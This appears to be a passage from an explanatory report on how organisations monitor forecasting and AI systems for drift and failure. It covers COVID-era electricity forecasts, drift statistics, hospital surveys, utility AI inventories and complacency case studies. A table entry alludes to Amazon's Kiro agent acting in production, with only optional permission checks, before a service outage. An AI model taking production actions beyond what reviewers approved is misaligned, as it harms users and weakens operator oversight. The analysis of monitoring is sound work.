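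The French electricity company EDF relies mainly on a generalised additive model (GAM), according to three of its researchers, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. A GAM adds up separate effects:

demand = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + error

Each x is an input, such as temperature or time of year, and each f is a curve fitted to past data. The researchers' version also uses the type of day, demand at the same time the day before, and demand a week before. They fitted 48 models, one for each half hour of the day, to data from 2012 to August 2019.

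A model like this assumes that people will behave as they did in the training years. Forecasters working by hand make the same assumption. To forecast demand for a Monday in March, staff in New England look at earlier Mondays in March with similar weather, according to ISO New England's *Forecasting consumer demand during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020).

### What the lockdowns changed

In March 2020 that assumption failed. Weekday demand in France and Italy began to follow a Saturday pattern, and in New England it resembled demand on a snow day, with a slow rise in the morning and more use in the afternoon. Bryson (2020) told US regulators in *Testimony of Mike Bryson, Senior Vice President* that daily peaks at PJM were 8 to 10 percent lower than they would otherwise have been for much of April and 12 to 14 percent lower in early May. In Britain, demand was at times 20 percent below the expected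 level. It fell to a record low of 13.4 gigawatts on 28 June, according to National Grid ESO, which then balanced the British grid.

The forecasts failed mainly because of concept drift. The weather and the calendar were ordinary, but demand on a cold Tuesday was no longer what it had been on cold Tuesdays before the lockdowns. Staff who checked only whether temperatures still resembled the training data would have found nothing wrong.

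The relation between weather and demand also kept changing. Households' electricity use depends more on the weather than offices' and factories' use does, and households now made up a larger share of demand. By summer, New England's demand was still below normal on mild days but sometimes above normal on hot, humid ones, probably because people were cooling their homes while offices reopened, according to ISO New England's *Checking in on consumer demand during the pandemic* (2020). A forecaster who had learned in April to subtract 5 percent would have forecast too low on a hot day in July.

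### Forecast errors in France and Britain

Obst and colleagues compared the standard French model with several adapted ones. The table gives the average size of the models' errors, whether too high or too low, as a percentage of actual demand.

| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Adaptive GAM, start of lockdown not marked | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
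| Adaptive GAM, start of lockdown marked | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| GAM corrected only with Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted mix of 12 forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The standard model's error more than tripled in the first month. The error then fell somewhat without refitting, partly because demand was recovering and partly because the model already used recent demand as an input. The best of the adapted methods had nearly returned to normal accuracy by the second period.

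These figures come from a test on past data that used recorded temperatures, whereas a real forecaster would have had only a weather forecast. Live errors with the same methods would probably have been somewhat larger. The standard model's row, however, overstates the errors in the forecasts EDF actually used, because experts were correcting the model's forecasts by hand.

Britain's figures come from live operation. National Grid ESO found forecasting "extremely difficult" in the first days of lockdown and bought extra reserve in case demand differed from the forecast, according to its *2019-20 End of Year Report Evidence Chapters* (2020). By May, its day-ahead forecasts were off by an average of 535 megawatts (MW), just within its benchmark of 546 MW, according to its *ESO Forward Plan 2020-21 Monthly Reporting* (2020).

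The recovery did not last. In August the average error was 510 MW against a benchmark of 447 MW, according to Current±'s trade report *National Grid ESO fails to hit benchmarks*, which suggests that June and July had also gone badly. The August benchmark was demanding because August demand had been steady and easy to forecast for three years, but in 2020 people disrupted that pattern by changing their holiday plans.

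### How the adaptive method re-weights recent data

A few days of lockdown data were far too little to fit a new model, so Obst and colleagues adjusted the old one. In the simplest version they kept each curve but put a multiplier in front of it. Every time new demand figures arrived, they chose the multipliers that would have given the best forecasts so far, with recent days counting for more. Data that are d days old get the weight

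e^(−μd)

where μ sets how fast old data lose influence. Suppose the weight halves every week. Then last week's data count half as much as today's, and data from four weeks ago count one-sixteenth as much.

The adaptive rows in the table use a more flexible method, the Kalman filter, which repeats four steps:

1. Multiply each effect by its current multiplier and add up the results to get a forecast.
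2. When actual demand is known, calculate the error.
3. Change the multipliers so as to remove part of that error. The filter keeps a running estimate of how uncertain the multipliers are, and the greater the uncertainty, the larger the change.
4. Use the new multipliers for the next forecast.

Figures that a forecasting company gave Tomich can illustrate the third step. Demand at 8 a.m., which has been 50,000 MW, drops to 45,000 MW. If demand stays there, a model that removes 20 percent of its error each day will next forecast 49,000 MW and then 48,200 MW, while one that removes 80 percent will forecast 46,000 MW and then 45,200 MW. If a public holiday caused the drop and demand returns to 50,000 MW the next day, the faster-correcting model's forecast will be 4,000 MW too low, compared with 1,000 MW for the slower one.

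The filter's corrections should therefore be larger after a sudden change than in ordinary weeks. Obst and colleagues sharply raised the filter's uncertainty on the first day of the lockdown, which let it make large corrections for a while. In a version of the filter that assumed the right multipliers were constant, this cut the error in the first month from 4.81 percent, hardly better than the standard model's, to 2.79 percent. So even a model that updates itself every day did much better when a person who knew about the lockdown intervened.

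Italy had locked down a week before France, so the researchers also tried applying the change in Italian demand to the French model. On the first two days this cut the typical error from 3,005 MW to 1,984 MW. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and by the second period the correction was producing nearly twice the error of the uncorrected model. The researchers meant it to cover only the first couple of weeks. An operator who had installed it in March and stopped reviewing it would have had less accurate forecasts by May than with the uncorrected model.

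Their most accurate forecast for the first month combined 12 methods, giving more weight to those that had recently done well. One method treated every day as a Saturday. Alone, it was less accurate than the standard model, but including it cut the combined forecast's error from 3.01 to 2.54 percent, because it forecast too little demand while the others forecast too much. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, similarly trained deep-learning models for New York using weekends from before the lockdown as substitutes for lockdown days, and found that this improved the forecasts.

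### Why forecasters noticed so quickly

Staff can check a demand forecast for six o'clock soon after that hour. In New England, they compared demand with the latest forecast throughout the day and reissued the forecast for all 24 hours if the two differed significantly. They also had a workable method for the pandemic, which was to forecast demand as if life were normal and then adjust for what they had observed over the previous days and weeks.

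Forecasting errors also cost money, but high costs did not always mean the forecast was wrong. Balancing the British grid cost £121.4 million in March 2020, against a benchmark of £81.1 million, partly because demand was hard to forecast. February had cost even more because of storms. In May the cost was £161 million, more than three times that month's benchmark, even though the demand forecast met its target, because very low demand was expensive to manage however well staff predicted it. Staff had to measure the forecasting model's error directly to find out whether it was at fault.

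The operators had people responsible for doing this, who reviewed the forecasts frequently and had the power to change them. The slides *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions* (Alonge and Edelson, 2020) show that New York's operator compared its regular production model with a separate COVID model. National Grid ESO published its average error every month beside a benchmark, and discussed its balancing costs with the regulator, Ofgem, at monthly meetings. The fault raised costs. According to Tomich, neither MISO nor PJM had seen any effect on reliability by mid-April.

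Governments also announced the lockdowns in advance, so forecasters did not have to infer from the data alone that something had changed. Other operators may not get such warning, and gradual changes, such as the spread of rooftop solar panels, come with no announcement. Adaptive models can make some gradual faults harder to notice. If a meter gradually starts to read too low, a model that adjusts to recent data will adjust to the error as well, and its forecasts will keep matching the faulty readings.

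### Forecasting with data centres on the grid

AI also makes electricity demand harder to forecast, because the data centres that run it are driving growth in demand from very large customers, as Utility Dive notes.

A large data centre poses a different problem from a lockdown. Suppose a network with 10,000 MW of demand connects a 300 MW data centre. A model fitted to earlier years will forecast about 3 percent too little, more than twice the French model's normal error. An adaptive model would adjust to a steady extra 300 MW within days. But if the owner moves its computing to another site one afternoon, the forecaster cannot predict the drop from past demand or the weather, and has to hear of it from the customer.

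Recent results at PJM suggest that forecasting remains accurate in ordinary conditions. PJM's error for hourly peaks was 1.17 percent in November 2025, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error* (2026). During a winter storm in January 2026, PJM overestimated demand, and its errors were relatively high. These figures do not isolate the effect of data centres, but they are a reason not to judge a forecast by its average error in a quiet month.

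### Measuring a change in the inputs

The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure of input drift. Staff divide an input into ranges, or bins, and compare the share of the training data in each bin (e) with the share of recent data (a):

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

If nothing has changed, every term is zero. Suppose half the hours in a forecasting model's training data were warmer than 12 degrees and half were cooler, but 70 percent of recent hours were warmer. Then

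PSI = (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7 / 0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

A rule of thumb from credit scoring is that a PSI below 0.1 indicates stability and one above 0.25 indicates a large shift, so 0.17 would call for a closer look. But with ten bins and 100 recent readings, the PSI averages about 0.09 even when nothing has changed, so a small sample can easily cross the lower limit by chance.

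The shift in the example may also be harmless. If the training data cover whole years and the recent data cover only May, the index reflects a normal seasonal difference. The training data include many warm days, so the model may still forecast them well. Comparing May with earlier Mays would remove most such false alarms.

PSI can also stay low when a model is failing badly. In March 2020, it would have stayed low if an operator had checked only temperatures. Checking the previous day's demand, another input to the French model, would have had a better chance of picking up the lockdown. An operator therefore needs to track every important input and, where possible, the model's errors.

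### Adding up small errors

Staff might set an alarm for any day on which a forecast is more than 3 percent wrong. That would catch a sudden failure, but a model could be 2 percent too high every day for a year without setting it off. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, addresses this by adding up errors over time:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the latest error and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total, S, grows when the error exceeds k and shrinks when it doesn't, but it never goes below zero, so a long run of accurate forecasts cannot offset later large errors. Staff investigate when S passes a limit, h.

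In this invented series, a positive error means the forecast was too high. The allowance is 1 and the limit is 4. Something changes on day 4.

| Day | Error (%) | Error minus allowance | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 4.7 |

The chart raises an alarm on day 7, four days into the problem, although no single error reached 3 percent. Larger faults show up sooner. The French model's average error in the first month of lockdown was 4.83 percent. If a forecast were too high by that much every day, S would pass the limit on the second day.

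This chart only detects forecasts that are too high. Staff need a second chart, with the signs reversed, for forecasts that are too low. In April 2020 MISO was forecasting too much demand, but its staff were already worried about forecasting too little once businesses reopened. That error could threaten reliability by leaving too little generation available.

Lowering the limit catches faults sooner but produces more false alarms. Operators can choose k and h by running the chart on a past year when the model worked well and counting the false alarms.

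### When real events are rare

A CUSUM chart requires outcome data, and many safety systems produce very little. Suppose a utility's model for warning of dangerous transformer faults used to catch 80 percent of them and now catches 60 percent. How many faults must occur before the utility can detect the decline?

The answer depends on how often staff are willing to be wrong. Suppose they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and want an 80 percent chance of noticing the fall if it has happened. With p₀ for the old sensitivity and p₁ for the new one, the usual approximation is

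n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent. With p₀ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.6,

n = [(0.658 + 0.412) / 0.2]² ≈ 28.6

so the utility needs about 29 real faults. In practice, its rule would be to investigate if the model missed 10 or more of the 29. A model that still caught 80 percent would miss that many about 5 percent of the time, and one that caught 60 percent would do so about 79 percent of the time.

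If the utility has five such faults a year, it will take nearly six years to see 29 of them. By then the weakened model will have missed about six more faults than it would have at its old sensitivity. A half-hourly demand forecast produces 29 results in less than 15 hours. Neighbouring half hours tend to share the same error, so those results give less information than 29 independent ones, but a failing forecast can still be noticed far sooner.

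Operators could shorten the wait by pooling their records. Ten utilities that use the same model and each record five faults a year would reach 29 in about seven months. But the pooled figures would mean little if the utilities had different transformers or recorded faults differently. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for self-driving cars. Companies test on different roads and have different access to information about crashes, so incident counts don't show whose cars are safer. Severe crashes are also so rare that proving a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

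Lin and colleagues also stress that a count of failures means little without the number of opportunities to fail. Missing two transformer faults in a year would be a good result if there had been 20 faults and a bad one if there had been three. If the model misses a fault that causes no visible damage, the utility may never record it, which makes the model's sensitivity look better than it is.

### What can stand in for outcomes

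Operators have to rely on indirect evidence when they cannot wait for enough real events, or when staff responses distort the outcomes, as with the sepsis model.

The most direct substitute is an injected test case, in which staff feed the system an event whose correct answer they already know. A utility could replay sensor readings from 29 past transformer faults in an afternoon and count how many the model catches. A simulated switch opening could have exposed FirstEnergy's frozen alarms in the same way, and process plants schedule similar proof tests for their safety devices. The result applies only to the kinds of fault that staff thought to include, and the model may miss new kinds. Readings inserted straight into the model would not reveal a broken sensor. A perfect score also means very little if the vendor has trained the model on the same 29 faults.

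Input checks require few resources, and they work even if no fault ever occurs. They can catch input drift, missing data, impossible values and a temperature sensor that has reported 18 degrees for a week. They cannot detect concept drift, or a software error that turns good inputs into bad outputs. They also produce alerts for harmless changes. If staff receive a drift warning every spring and find nothing wrong, they will probably stop investigating, even when a later warning is real.

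Comparing a model's forecasts with those of a second method can reveal faults in the model itself. The second method can be as crude as assuming that tomorrow's demand will equal demand on the same day last week. If the forecasts suddenly diverge, at least one is wrong, although staff still have to work out which. Agreement is less informative, particularly when both methods rely on the same historical data. At the start of the French lockdown, nearly all the models that Obst and colleagues compared forecast too much demand, so comparing most of them with one another would not have revealed the error. The Saturday model's forecasts differed because it rested on a different assumption.

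Finally, experts can review a random sample of cases by hand. The sample has to include cases that the system did not flag, or the review will find false alarms but no misses. This takes a lot of work when misses are rare. If 1 in 1,000 unflagged transformer readings hides a fault, a sample of 200 has an 18 percent chance of including at least one, and the utility would need to review about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. Reviewers can improve the odds by concentrating on cases just below the alert threshold, but they will then overlook faults that the model scored very low. They should also record their own judgement before they see the model's, since an expert who knows that the system found nothing may look less carefully.

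## How many operators keep checking: surveys and inventories

Grid forecasters corrected their models quickly in 2020, while more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model in 2025. Finding out which outcome is more common requires a count across many operators rather than a handful of cases. A large survey of US hospitals comes fairly close to such a count, but state regulators only began asking utilities similar questions in 2026.

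### What hospitals report

The American Hospital Association invites every US hospital to take its technology survey. The person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer, answers it. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the replies for the US health department. Their latest figures come from 2,253 non-federal acute-care hospitals (51 percent of those invited) that replied between April and September 2024.

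The association first asked whether each hospital used "any machine learning or other predictive models" that display results in its patient record system. In 2024, 71 percent said they did. The question also covers older methods, such as APACHE IV, an intensive care severity score that does not use machine learning. The survey therefore describes how hospitals treat predictive software in general.

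Hospitals with such models then reported what share of the models they had evaluated on their own data. They answered separately for accuracy, bias (such as more false alarms for one group of patients than another) and "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". The bottom row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the published figures, so it is approximate.

| Models evaluated, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
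|---|---|---|---|
| All or most | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Some or few | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| Don't know | 15% | 21% | 18% |
| None | about 3% | about 5% | about 3% |

79 percent of these hospitals monitored at least some of their models after launch (the sum of the first two rows, allowing for rounding). Very few said they monitored none. But 42 percent did not report monitoring most of their models, and nearly half of those hospitals did not know whether they monitored any.

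The "don't know" answers are worrying because they came from the person at each hospital who was supposed to know most. When the association separately asked who was accountable for evaluating models, only 3 percent of hospitals chose "none of the above". If the same hospitals answered both questions, at least 15 percent had someone accountable for evaluation, but their respondent did not know whether models were monitored after launch.

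Most hospitals named several accountable parties. The form listed five, including a senior executive, a committee for predictive models and the IT staff, and 38 percent of hospitals ticked four or five of them. Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. The comparison seems generous, because those three groups have different jobs, while the hospitals only ticked boxes. A hospital that ticked four might divide the work carefully, or each group might assume that another is checking. The association also did not ask who could switch a model off.

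### What counted as monitoring

A hospital could truthfully answer "all models" to a question about "evaluation or monitoring" if it tested every model once, a month after launch, and never checked them again. The survey therefore doesn't distinguish such a hospital from one that reviews its models every quarter.

The answers also count every model equally, regardless of how much harm each could do. Suppose a hospital has ten models, eight for billing and scheduling, one for sepsis and one for falls. If it monitors only the first eight, it can answer "most". A second hospital with the same ten models that monitors only the sepsis and fall models would have to answer "some" or "few", though it is probably safer. This problem may be growing, since billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses between 2023 and 2024, when the share of hospitals using predictive models for billing rose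 from 36 to 61 percent.

The hospitals that did not reply may also differ from those that did. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership, region and similar characteristics, but they could not correct for differences in diligence, and a hospital with a well-run monitoring programme may be more willing to fill in a form about it. If only 40 percent of the missing hospitals monitored all or most of their models, the true figure would be about 49 percent rather than 58 percent.

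Some hospitals that answered "don't know" probably do have their models checked, because a hospital chain may monitor them at headquarters without the local respondent knowing. Even so, 58 percent looks too high as an estimate of continuing review, because the question did not require repeated checks or any power to act on them.

### Whether checking increased

Chang and colleagues also report that the share of hospitals using predictive models rose from 66 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2024, but the survey form changed between those years. In 2023, respondents chose from a single list containing "machine learning," "other predictive models," "neither" and "don't know." In 2024, they answered "yes," "no" or "don't know" for machine learning and again for other models. People tend to say yes more often when a form asks about each item separately, so the new format may account for some of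 the rise.

The evidence that hospitals tested more of their models is better, because the questions on accuracy and bias appear to have stayed the same. The share of hospitals that tested any models for accuracy rose only from 80 to 82 percent. The share that tested all or most of their models rose from 63 to 71 percent for accuracy and from 44 to 57 percent for bias. Hospitals that were already testing seem to have extended the work to more models. Part of the change could still come from a different mix of respondents, since the response rate fell from 58 to 51 percent.

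In 2023 the association did not ask about monitoring after launch, so no comparable trend can be measured for it. Accuracy testing can stop when a model goes live, so the increase could reflect better checks before launch and no change afterwards.

Testing did not become more common at independent hospitals. Among those using predictive models, 44 percent tested all or most of them for accuracy in 2023 and 41 percent did in 2024. The share among hospitals in multi-hospital systems rose from 66 to 76 percent.

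### Small hospitals and large ones

Independent hospitals were also less likely to monitor their models after launch, as were small and rural ones. The last column of the table below is the share of hospitals that use predictive models multiplied by the share of those hospitals that did not report monitoring all or most of their models. The second share includes hospitals that answered "don't know".

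| Type of hospital, 2024 | Use predictive models | Users that monitor all or most | All hospitals of this type that use models but do not report monitoring most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 58% | 30% |
| Independent | 37% | 38% | 23% |
| Part of a system | 86% | 62% | 33% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 53% | 28% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% | 34% |
| Rural | 56% | 51% | 27% |
| Urban | 81% | 62% | 31% |

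Among hospitals that use predictive models, independent hospitals are less likely than those in a system to keep checking them. But hospitals in systems are much more likely to use the models at all, so a larger share of them have poorly monitored models than of independent hospitals. A programme aimed only at small rural hospitals would help those with the lowest rates of monitoring but miss most patients, because large hospitals treat far more people.

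Independent hospitals may also find it harder to catch up. Only 23 percent of those using predictive models had built any themselves, compared with 55 percent of hospitals in health systems. A hospital that can build a model probably has staff who can test one. About 80 percent of hospitals of both kinds used models from the company that supplies their patient records, as they did with the sepsis model.

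### New York orders an inventory

Utilities first need to find out what AI they have. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* reports that they have 60 days to file the first reports, so these are due by mid-November. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) says the order covers gas, water and electric companies.

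Each utility must list every use of AI in its operations and disclose its policies, procedures and protocols for the technology. The commission will compare these with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks, Utility Dive reports. Officials also want to know what type of AI each system uses, such as machine learning or generative AI. They will use the reports to decide what further regulation the state needs.

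Some uses are already public. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to find potential equipment problems and improve inspections and mapping. National Grid has a system that helps free up grid capacity for large new customers. But the commission wrote that the full extent of AI in the state's utilities "remains unclear".

The definition of AI used in the first inventories could make them hard to compare. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Read broadly, that includes demand forecasts that use decades-old statistical methods, and perhaps some conventional control software. Two utilities with the same equipment could file lists of very different lengths because one read the definition narrowly. The second round of reports should be more informative because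 it will show the commission which systems each utility has added or dropped.

### Arizona and Connecticut

Arizona began earlier and with more optimism. On 24 March 2026, utility commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opened an inquiry into using AI to deliver energy and water "more efficiently and reliably", according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026). EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026) reports that the inquiry asks electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI in planning, forecasting, storm response and buying equipment, and that a workshop will follow later in the year. Among water companies, the inquiry covers only the larger ones, classes A and B. If water resembles health care, the smaller companies it leaves out are the least likely to check their systems.

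In October 2026 Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the state's utility regulator to review utilities' use of AI. The petition does not yet oblige utilities to report anything. The proposed scope includes forecasts of energy and water demand, the operation of power plants and water treatment systems, and outside vendors, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*. Utilities would state each system's objectives and level of human oversight.

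Asking about oversight of each system improves on asking for general policies, and including vendors should help uncover AI built into purchased equipment.

The petitioners offer little evidence of harm. They point out that recent California wildfires were ten times bigger than an AI forecast used by a utility there had predicted. That is a serious error, but it does not show whether the utility was comparing its forecasts with actual fires. They also cite reports that conventional weather models predicted a February storm in the north-east better than AI models did, but they acknowledge that they do not know whether any utility in the region had relied on AI. Their figure that 47 percent of US employees work for organisations that have adopted AI tools covers every kind of employer. Their stronger argument for the review is that nobody outside Connecticut's utilities knows how much AI the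 utilities use.

An EEPower article makes the bolder claim that most utilities have more AI than their leaders realise, often with no single owner accountable for it. The article offers no data, and its author advocates better record-keeping. The claim is plausible because AI often arrives inside other products, and a complete inventory could test it.

### From an inventory to a count

None of these inquiries provides a representative count of control rooms that have stopped checking their AI. Such a count isn't possible yet because it requires a list of systems, which officials in New York and Connecticut did not have in autumn 2026. The hospital figures are a poor substitute. Hospitals mostly use predictive models to advise staff, so we can learn little from them about a utility whose software schedules power stations or doses water.

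An inventory with policies attached would still leave the main question open. Regulators could get much closer by asking for four more facts about each system:

- when the utility last checked it against actual results;
- who did the check;
- what the utility changed as a result;
- who can switch the system off.

Commission staff could verify a random sample of the answers instead of all of them. Suppose they picked 100 listed systems at random, asked for the records, and found no check in the past year for 30 of them. They would estimate that 30 percent of all listed systems had no recorded check in that year, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. That would be a far better guide than hundreds of unverified forms. Staff should sample more heavily from systems that can act on the grid directly, because, as EEPower notes, drift in a grid-balancing program can lead to a bad control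 action within moments, while drift in a demand forecast leads to a bad purchase.

US banks should already have some of these records, because the 2011 guidance on model risk called for them to log validation dates. Supervisors could count the overdue validations, though the count would omit generative AI and miss validations that were signed off but not actually done.

Utilities are also most likely to leave a system off their inventories when nobody is responsible for it, just as Knight Capital had lost track of Power Peg. A random sample of listed systems would therefore understate the problem. Regulators could look for missing systems by comparing each inventory with the utility's software contracts and with vendors' customer lists.

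## Why organisations stop checking

In the table below, the "last real check" is the last time before the fault was discovered that anyone is known to have tested whether the system did its job.

| Case | Last real check | Warnings available | Who owned the review | What exposed the fault | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model at Michigan (AI) | The vendor's own validation | Nurses' complaints about alerts in 2020 | A committee on clinical AI | A study by the university's researchers | Alerts paused in April 2020, new version in November 2024 |
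| Amazon's Kiro (AI) | Not public | Kiro's request for permission, if it was switched on | The engineers using Kiro, with no mandatory second reviewer | The service went down | Mandatory peer review for production access |
| Knight's order router (older automation) | None of Power Peg after staff moved its counter in 2005 | A $7.5 million loss in 2011, and 97 emails that morning | A supervisory team that mostly confirmed controls existed | Unwanted trades as soon as the market opened | A $12 million penalty and an outside consultant |
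| FirstEnergy's alarms (older automation) | A check that programs were running, but not that alarms arrived | Earlier alarm failures, flat paper charts, calls from neighbours | IT staff for the servers, nobody for the alarms themselves | Phone calls and failing power lines | A mandatory alarm monitor, under a standard approved in 2016 |
| Demand forecasts in 2020 (mostly statistical models or AI) | The same day | Forecast errors and announced lockdowns | Forecasting staff | Routine comparison with actual demand | Staff corrected the forecasts |

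Only the forecasters found their fault through a routine check. They also had the easiest job, because actual demand arrived within hours.

Staff at Knight and FirstEnergy had warnings but no clear duty to follow them up, whereas Amazon had moved too fast to set up a reliable check.

Michigan's nurses could tell that there were too many alerts, but they could not see how many patients the model missed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge a model's accuracy across a population. That requires someone to collect and count the results.

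### Attention goes to the tasks that demand it

The classic evidence for automation complacency comes from a laboratory study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 people used a PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant in some conditions, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes in others.

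After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at catching the misses of an automated routine with constant reliability than those of one with variable reliability. Some of the constant routines performed poorly, so trust in a good machine cannot be the whole explanation. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. They could evidently do the job but neglected it when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

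Experience does not seem to solve the problem. A later review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that experts become complacent too and that simple practice does not fix this. It reaches a similar conclusion about automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

Those findings concern older automation, but Sánchez describes several newer experiments with AI. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. The product was simulated and made far more errors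 than a real one would, so the study is better evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead people than of how often they do so in a clinic.

Another experiment is closer to what happened at FirstEnergy, because it tested how people perform when an automated system fails to alert them. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers the AI had failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

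Training may not be enough either. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the course reduced the effect.

People also follow bad advice from other people. When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert, the doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount. A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's conclusion may therefore add little protection.

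These experiments explain why someone using a system might miss its mistakes, but not why a hospital's managers go three years without scheduling a test, whether by decision or omission. They also suggest that an operator should not count on busy users to notice a decline in the system's performance. In the 1993 experiment, people monitored well when they had nothing else to do, so reviewers probably need time set aside for the job.

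### Too many alarms to investigate

On 22 June 2009, a Washington metro train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people and sending another 52 to hospital. Conventional automation, not AI, controlled the trains. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes how the transit authority's checks broke down over several years.

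The system located trains with track circuits. In each section of track, a transmitter sends a signal through the rails to a receiver. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the receiver loses it and the system marks the section as occupied. At Fort Totten, a fault in the electronics produced a false signal that reached the receiver through the equipment racks, so the section appeared empty when a train was on it. The system sent the train behind a command to travel at 55 mph and kept sending it until the crash.

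The circuit had missed almost every train for five days. Most trains coasted through the section and were detected again in the next one. The danger became acute when a train stopped entirely inside the faulty section.

The control-room software raised an alarm each time the circuit gave a false reading. But it was also raising about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week across the network, or one every 76 seconds. About 5,000 were for sections that looked occupied when they were empty, and 3,000 were for sections that looked empty when a train was there. The software classed these alarms as minor, displayed them briefly and deleted them without requiring any action. The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, who could not have been expected to foresee the collision.

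If each alarm had taken five minutes to investigate, a week's alarms would have needed about 670 hours of work, or 17 full-time staff. Controllers could not realistically have followed them all up, however diligent they were, so this problem is different from complacency. The authority needed fewer false alarms and a way to pick out the alarms that signalled real danger. After the crash, it began working with its software supplier on real-time alerts and a better way to filter out false alarms.

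Operators can create the same problem by adding monitors to their AI systems. Suppose a utility has 50 models and checks ten inputs to each one every day, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per check. Its staff will receive about 25 false alarms a day. If it instead checks one overall measure per model each week, they will receive two or three a week, few enough for someone to investigate.

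### How a fault becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Engineers and managers analysed the damage, and as the shuttles returned safely, they came to see it as an acceptable risk, even though the design did not allow for it. In Vaughan's account, they were mostly following the organisation's rules, and each decision seemed reasonable in light of the previous one.

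Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the pressures that push an organisation in this direction. Managers try to cut costs, and staff try to reduce their workload. Both notice the savings quickly but may get no comparable signal that they are approaching the limit of safe operation. Many small, sensible savings can therefore add up to a dangerous way of working.

The Fort Totten circuit fits both descriptions. Since December 2007 it had been "bobbing", or switching between occupied and vacant with no train there. The maintenance centre opened a work order in February 2008 and closed it that September with no record of what anyone had done, and the bobbing continued.

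On 17 June 2009, a crew replaced a part and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 percent to get the circuit working. The extra power also made the false signal strong enough to hide trains. The crew saw the circuit bobbing, replaced a card, watched two trains pass, reported the problem and went off duty. A second crew doing routine maintenance also saw the bobbing but did not report it, because it stopped while they were investigating.

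Bobbing must have looked more like a nuisance than a danger. When a circuit wrongly shows a train, other trains slow down or stop, which is inconvenient but safe. Staff had often seen bobbing, and drivers were used to briefly losing their speed commands. The installation crew's supervisor thought technicians should shut down a faulty circuit and deal with the consequences later, but told investigators, "The mentality now is move trains." In the five days before the crash, maintenance staff completed 48 other work orders, most of them for problems that stopped controllers from setting routes.

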